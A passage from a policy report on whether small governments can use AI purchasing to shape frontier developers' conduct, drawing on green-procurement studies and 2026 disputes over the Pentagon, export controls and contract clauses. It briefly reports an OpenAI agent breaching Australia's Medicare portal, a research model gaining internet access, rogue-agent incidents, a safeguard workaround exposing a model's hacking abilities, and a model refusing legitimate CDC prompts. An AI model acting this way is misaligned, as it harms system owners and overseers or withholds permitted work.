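Simcoe and Toffel also tried to explain why private builders followed. They found that more architects, engineers and contractors qualified as LEED specialists where a city had a rule. Builders had been reluctant to try LEED without local experts, who had been reluctant to train without customers. The cities' own buildings gave those experts their first work. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the explanation that the rules worked by making people aware of LEED.

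AI testing may have a similar problem. Developers and software companies have little reason to commission independent tests if there are few good testers, and testers have little reason to invest if nobody has to hire them. Singapore has begun accrediting testing firms but does not require government vendors to use them. If it did, the work might support testing firms that private customers and neighbouring governments could also hire. This could happen even if Singapore were not an important customer of the frontier developers.

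There are good reasons not to apply the 30% figure to AI. Governments accounted for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, far more than any small government's share of AI sales. LEED buildings could also earn 3% to 5% more rent, so private builders had a financial reason to build them. Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their results to markets where the government buys little and the investment brings few direct benefits. They also measured LEED registrations, not energy savings.

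### When suppliers barely responded

Swedish authorities had much less success with cleaning contracts. *Using Public Procurement to Implement Environmental Policy* (Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues, 2015) examines 337 purchases of cleaning services from 2009 and 2010. The authorities used 28 environmental criteria, on matters such as chemicals, vehicles and eco-labelled products. The paper examines whether these criteria affected which companies bid, how many bid, and which bids met the compulsory requirements.

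The criteria had little effect on which companies bid, and Lundberg and colleagues conclude that suppliers generally did not adapt to them. This is partly an inference, because the data cover only bids, and a company could have changed how it cleaned without changing how often it bid. But the researchers could not identify a specific environmental goal behind the green criteria in any of the purchases, and they found that the authorities planned to follow up on the criteria in only 10% of them.

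The results for management systems are the most relevant to AI. About 60% of the purchases required the company to have an environmental management system, meaning documented procedures for handling its effects on the environment, and 30% required a certificate. In the main analysis, contracts with this type of requirement drew roughly a fifth fewer qualified bids, and the bids they did receive were more likely to be disqualified. The drop in bids was no longer statistically significant under a wider definition of potential suppliers. There was no sign that the added paperwork made the cleaning greener.

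ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard in Australia's optional clause, is also about procedures. A government that asked for this certificate, or for Singapore's Cyber Trust Mark, without checking what the company actually does could easily repeat the Swedish result. Monitoring may help. In the Swedish data, bids were more likely to qualify when the authority included monitoring among its criteria, perhaps because companies took those tenders more seriously.

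Other studies are more encouraging. *Environmental Criteria and Clauses in Public Procurement* (Deschamps, Maréchal and Morand, 2026) analysed 50,000 French purchases from 2022 and 2023 and found that environmental conditions increased the number of bidders. Conditions therefore do not always drive companies away, although more bids do not necessarily mean better products. *The greener, the better* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida) found that American companies that won green federal contracts reduced their emissions relative to their size and became more productive. The programme it studied covers about a sixth of the federal procurement budget, so the evidence concerns a buyer that companies can hardly ignore.

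### Why the historical record flatters purchasing

Most accounts of these cases come from people who had reason to like them. Nader had lobbied for the airbag order, and Westling ran the international technology procurement project that his book describes. People have little reason to write about a tender that included an unusual requirement, got no bids and was quietly reissued without it.

Published accounts very likely overstate how often purchasing changes a technology, because people write up successes more often than failures. The error can be large. Suppose governments make 100 attempts and ten succeed. If people write up eight of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, a reader will find 17 accounts, eight of them successes. Purchasing will appear to work almost half the time, when it works only a tenth of the time.

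A list compiled while projects were still running partly corrects for the tendency to remember the successful ones, because its author could not yet tell which would work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Technology Procurement as a Market Transformation Tool* contains such a list. It includes Stockholm's purchase of traffic lights that used 85% less energy, an American light-bulb project that was "under revision," and unfinished international projects for motors, copiers and clothes dryers.

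Statistical studies can have their own selection problem. *The Innovation Impact of CO2PL-Based Public Procurement* (Ryu, Schotanus and Titl, 2026) examines whether companies innovated as a result of winning Dutch tenders that give an advantage to holders of the CO2 Performance Ladder, a certificate for companies that measure and reduce their emissions. Of the 20,223 companies in the procurement data, only 599 also had the patent data needed for the study.

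The researchers described four scores for a company's patents and chose technical quality as their main outcome. Their theoretical reason was that the other scores partly reflect finance and demand, but they also said that technical quality was the only score with a robust link to the tenders. If four independent measures each had a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, there would be a 19% chance that at least one did. The link may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than if they had chosen the measure before seeing the data.

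### What the successes had in common

The table compares the five cases on conditions that might explain why a purchase worked. Pharmac counts as a success on price only.

| | Airbags | Refrigerators | Energy Star | Massachusetts | Pharmac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the buyer measure it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the change cheap for the seller? | No, but the government paid | Unclear | Yes | Cheap to program, costly as a precedent | No, it lowered the seller's margin |
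| Were there rival sellers? | One bidder | Yes, in a competition | Many | Few finished alternatives | Yes for generics, fewer for new drugs |
| Was an order certain? | 5,000 cars | About 600 units | All new federal purchases | No | Yes, for the chosen drug |
| Was there a law pushing the same way? | Yes, from 1984 | None evident | No, a voluntary label | No | Not on price |

Massachusetts could measure what it wanted as well as the others could, so a clear specification was not enough. Rival bidders were not always necessary either, since the airbag order needed only one willing company. Massachusetts differed most clearly from the others in offering no certain reward for complying and having no finished alternative if Microsoft refused. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since people chose which cases to write up.

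Charlotte Leire and Carl Dalhammar, researchers at IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University, carried out a broader review. According to the institute's summary, they found that the long-term effects of green purchasing often differ from the short-term ones, and that the outcome depends on how purchasing interacts with other policies, such as labels and talks with industry. That fits the airbag and Energy Star cases, where purchasing promoted the same change as a rule or a label.

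### Whether frontier models meet the same conditions

Some safety conditions for frontier models are as easy to measure as a refrigerator's power consumption. An agency can tell whether a developer's incident report arrived within 72 hours, or whether a model passed a published test. It is much harder to measure whether the developer trains its models responsibly. Test scores can also become outdated, as Energy Star's standard had by 1997, but sooner. A tender should probably refer to the current version of a test and specify who updates it, because a fixed score could become trivial or irrelevant before the contract ends.

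The closest equivalent to a computer's sleep mode is a document the developer has already written for someone else, such as an incident report to another government. Delaying a new AI model is not comparable, because in the bargaining model a delay costs the developer far more than a small government's account is worth.

Several companies develop frontier models, so a government has more alternatives than Massachusetts had in 2005. But an alternative must already work when the government threatens to switch. Singapore can replace the model behind Pair Chat and has its own tests for comparing models. An agency whose only AI assistant is built into its office software is closer to Massachusetts's position.

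Small governments rarely guarantee an order, and this is perhaps the easiest thing for them to change. A group of agencies could follow the Swedish refrigerator buyers and promise a fixed number of subscriptions to the first developer that meets a published list of conditions.

Small jurisdictions could also pay for the condition themselves, as the American road safety agency paid for airbags. The illustrative outside audit of a developer's laboratory would cost US$15 million a year. Split across the roughly 270,000 staff of New Zealand's core public service, Singapore's public sector and Ontario's public service, that is about US$56 each, or about 15% on top of a US$30-a-month subscription. New Zealand's core public service alone would have to pay about US$233 per employee. The developer could no longer object to the expense, but it might still refuse because an audit could reveal things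 it would prefer to keep private. Taxpayers might also reasonably object to covering this expense for a rich company.

A small government will find it harder to back its purchases with a law. By the time Ford delivered its Tempos, Dole had signed a rule requiring airbags or automatic belts in every new car sold in the United States, though the rule would lapse if enough states passed seat belt laws. A developer negotiating with New Zealand faces no prospect of a similar rule there. The EU's AI Act may help indirectly, by making developers produce documents that other customers can ask for.

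The largest difference between these earlier purchases and frontier AI contracts is who benefits. An airbag protects the person who buys the car, an efficient refrigerator cuts its owner's electricity bill, and a LEED building earns more rent, so private customers had their own reasons to want these products once government purchases had made them available. A bank that subscribes to a frontier model gets some benefit from better security at the developer's laboratory, but very little from tests of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Conditions that protect the customer, such as notice of a breach, are therefore much more likely to spread from one government's contract to the wider market than conditions that protect everyone else.

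## What the disputes of 2026 showed about who sets the terms

In the earlier cases, buyers mostly wanted sellers to do more than they were already doing. In 2026 the US defence department instead used its buying power to press Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use its models. In June an American export order cut customers off from two of Anthropic's models, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal. New Zealand, Singapore and the Canadian provinces could face all three kinds of problem.

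### The Pentagon asks for fewer limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to US$200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills people without human control.

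In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any developer that wanted military work would face the same demand.

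On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly two days later. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon made the label official on 3 March.

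The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that the military call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. He also argued that a hostile company could tamper with a model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

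Drawing on Anthropic's knowledge of its own product, Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

A small government might sympathise with the Pentagon. New Zealand officials would have reason to object if a company in San Francisco could decide what their police may do with a product they had paid for. But a buyer that dislikes a limit can choose another vendor, and a contract that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. A country without an AI statute might have no rule on whether a model is reliable enough for the job.

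Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see what users type, change the model or shut it down, so it had to trust its customer to keep a promise it could not check. Government buyers are usually in the same position when a developer promises to behave responsibly.

### What refusing could have cost Anthropic

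The Pentagon agreement was worth at most US$100 million a year. Hegseth's ban put far more revenue at risk because it applied to every company that works for the military. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, reinstating the measures could cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value.

In terms of the bargaining model, the Pentagon had made refusing cost Anthropic far more than the profit from the Pentagon's account, and Anthropic still refused. The company said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A small buyer has almost no chance of changing a term that a developer's leaders care about this much, though it may benefit if it wants the same limits.

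No small government could threaten a developer's other customers in this way, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Hegseth had no authority to do so.

An ordinary request had worked better the year before. The commercial version of Claude was refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, so Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. A health ministry elsewhere that ran into the same problem would have a decent chance of getting similar help, since its reason for asking would be easy to verify.

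Anthropic also had some bargaining power because officials wanted its technology. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for cyber defence, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. But the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, so competition between developers helped the Pentagon, which wanted fewer limits.

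### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another vendor.

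The second case, in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. At a hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas was more concerned about future models and said AI would be "totally different" in three months.

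On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to do work that the Pentagon thought its contracts allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but the California ruling stops it from banning contractors' other business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed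 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

Katsas's worry about future models also applies to small buyers, although they may fear the opposite change, that safeguards could become weaker. A government that signs a two-year contract is also buying models that don't exist yet, so a safety condition should cover replacements as well as the current model.

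### A new American purchasing clause

While the lawsuits continued, the GSA, the federal purchasing agency, was writing standard terms for AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to every contract for AI capabilities and gave the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", much as the Pentagon wanted. After companies objected, the June draft limited the government to the purposes described in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft also stated that vendors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

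Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still unhappy with the revised draft, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. The GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued its final version at the end of September.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the result. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its answers materially more biased or degrades its performance. Officials may run automated safety tests and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor must also make "reasonable efforts" to design and train the model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty.

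The clause took effect on 19 October and overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its regulations, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

Of the general purchasing clauses discussed here, this one comes closest to a binding commitment on developer conduct, because it covers both training and changes to safeguards. But the provisions that Will and Wiley describe do not require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or protect a model's weights.

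The clause may also not cover some developers. The contractor only has to pass its duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". If a cloud provider runs a model without letting the developer see any government data, the clause may not apply to the developer, even though the developer is the company most likely to know that a safeguard has weakened.

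A small government could ask vendors for copies of the notices they send under this clause. Providing them should take about as little effort as forwarding the incident reports in the bargaining example.

American terms could also make a developer less willing to change a model for another government. The June draft asked vendors to give 30 days' notice before modifying a model to comply with a non-US government's requirement, according to Parker Poe (2026). Under such a term, a developer would have to notify its American government customers before changing its shared model to satisfy New Zealand.

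### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

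The Commerce Department issued the order under export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that it believed people could get similar results from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

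Foreign customers had no say in the order and no warning of it. Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again for the Pentagon dispute, while others thought the company had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US export control on a particular frontier model. Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. The law firm advised customers to check whether a substitute met their rules on data handling and validation before switching. It also warned that the order might particularly affect customers whose software automatically adopted the latest model.

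Anthropic said it was working to restore access as soon as possible but gave no date. It made Fable 5.2 generally available on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so a model of this class was back on sale within five months. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards.

### How Singapore and New Zealand responded

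In Singapore, the MP Kenneth Tiong asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier models, how the government would secure it, and how far behind the frontier it would be acceptable to fall. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied on 7 July that frontier models helped with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these were a small part of demand and capable models were already available for most other work. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, so it planned to use several providers. It did not say what lag would be acceptable.

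This answer is sensible for an assistant that drafts emails but weaker for cyber defence, where being even a few months behind attackers could matter a great deal. Using several providers would have helped in June, because the order named only Anthropic's models.

New Zealand's officials expected to depend on American technology too. In a briefing of 23 June, *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), officials at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade told ministers that the country was "likely to rely on US AI models". Pax Silica is an American-led group on AI and its supply chains. The officials recommended that embassy staff observe its summit in Washington that week, partly to discuss access to frontier models, including early access, with the US government and companies.

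The United States would let New Zealand attend only if it endorsed a statement supporting "pro-innovation regulation" of AI. Officials considered this broadly consistent with New Zealand's existing policy, so the condition was easy to meet. A government planning strict rules for AI developers might have found it harder to sign. Joining the group also did not guarantee access, since the June order barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of Singapore and Australia, which were already members.

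### What a supply commitment is worth against Washington

Suppose a ministry had bought Fable 5 under a contract that required six months' notice before the service ended. Anthropic would still have had to defy the order to keep the model running for the ministry's staff. Its standard terms let it suspend a service it reasonably believes would break the law, and even a negotiated contract may excuse a company from obligations that the law forbids it to meet. The illustrative incident clause has the same weakness, because it requires up to six months of continued service after termination.

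The ministry could still ask for promises that an export order would not normally prevent a developer from keeping:

- notice within hours of receiving the order
- a refund for the unused part of the subscription
- a move to an unrestricted model at no extra cost
- an application for an export licence, if one is available

If the ministry had prepaid US$1.2 million for a year and lost access after three months, the refund would be US$900,000. That might not cover the cost of retesting a public service on another model, or the harm to people who couldn't use the service in the meantime.

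A government is better protected from losing access to a model if it runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, but the company had no technical way to shut down the Claude models on Pentagon systems. A small government with its own copy would be similarly hard to cut off. However, using that copy might violate an export order, and the developer might be unable to supply a newer one. A model with publicly available weights is harder for any government to withdraw, but it may be less capable.

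A supply commitment is therefore most useful against a developer's own business decisions, such as retiring an old model. To deal with the American government's decisions, a small government has to use diplomacy and keep alternatives ready.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI’s Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

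Australia's Privacy Act already generally required organisations that hold personal information to report breaches likely to cause serious harm. That duty falls mainly on the organisation whose system was breached, which can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The Act has no general rule requiring an AI developer to warn the victim when its agent gets into someone else's system. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic could not fill this gap, because Anthropic was not the developer involved and the memorandum created no enforceable duties.

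An ordinary purchasing contract might not have helped. Such contracts usually require a vendor to report problems with the service it supplies, but an agent working for someone else could enter a government system while running on a model the government has never bought. The illustrative incident clause has the same gap because it covers only models supplied under the contract.

A buyer could add a sentence to cover this kind of incident:

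> The Developer must notify the Agency's security officer within 72 hours of learning that an AI system it operates has entered any Government computer system without permission, whether or not the Government has bought that AI system.

This promise should be fairly easy for a developer to make, because it applies only when the developer's own system has entered that government's computers. It would not have guaranteed early notice in the Medicare case, where at least 63 days passed between the breach and the notice, because the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI learned what its agent had done.

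The added sentence would also bind only developers that sign it. Australia's turn towards regulation therefore makes sense, since a law could cover a developer that sells the government nothing. Enforcing a law against an American company might be difficult, though a developer with many Australian customers would have reason to comply. A small government could reasonably do both, putting the sentence in its next contract while it works on a law.

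### Who obtained commitments on developer conduct

The American government obtained the broadest new commitments in 2026, not all of them through purchasing. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of any kind.

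On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and it is too early to tell how demanding the audits will be.

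The accord could still help smaller governments. If the new auditors examine laboratory security, New Zealand could ask for their findings. Sharing these would cost the developer far less than the separate audit in the bargaining example, though the developer might refuse to share sensitive details.

Developers also slowed some of their own work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

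On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Under the assumptions of the bargaining example, delaying a release by six weeks would cost a developer about US$144 million in margin. Anthropic delayed training, so its next release may not be delayed by the full six weeks, but the company accepted a cost that a small buyer could not have imposed.

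The safety benefit may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The developers can also still decide when their pauses end.

The table compares what each government sought or obtained in 2026 with what the developers did themselves.

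| Who acted | Result for developer conduct | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Sought fewer limits on use; Anthropic kept two | Pentagon may exclude Claude from defence work |
| GSA | Notice when guardrails weaken; reasonable efforts to train for accuracy | Binding in contracts that include the clause |
| White House | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | Voluntary |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Pauses in training; Anthropic's hold on general releases | The companies' own decisions |
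| Australia and Singapore | Co-operation on safety research and testing | Non-binding memoranda |
| New Zealand, Singapore and Canadian provinces, as customers | None in any published contract | None |

None of the published contracts or purchasing rules from New Zealand, Singapore or the Canadian provinces produced a specific commitment from a frontier developer about how it trains, tests, secures or releases its models. An unpublished agreement could contain one. Singapore and other governments asked frontier companies for more transparency in October, but that request was not part of any purchase.
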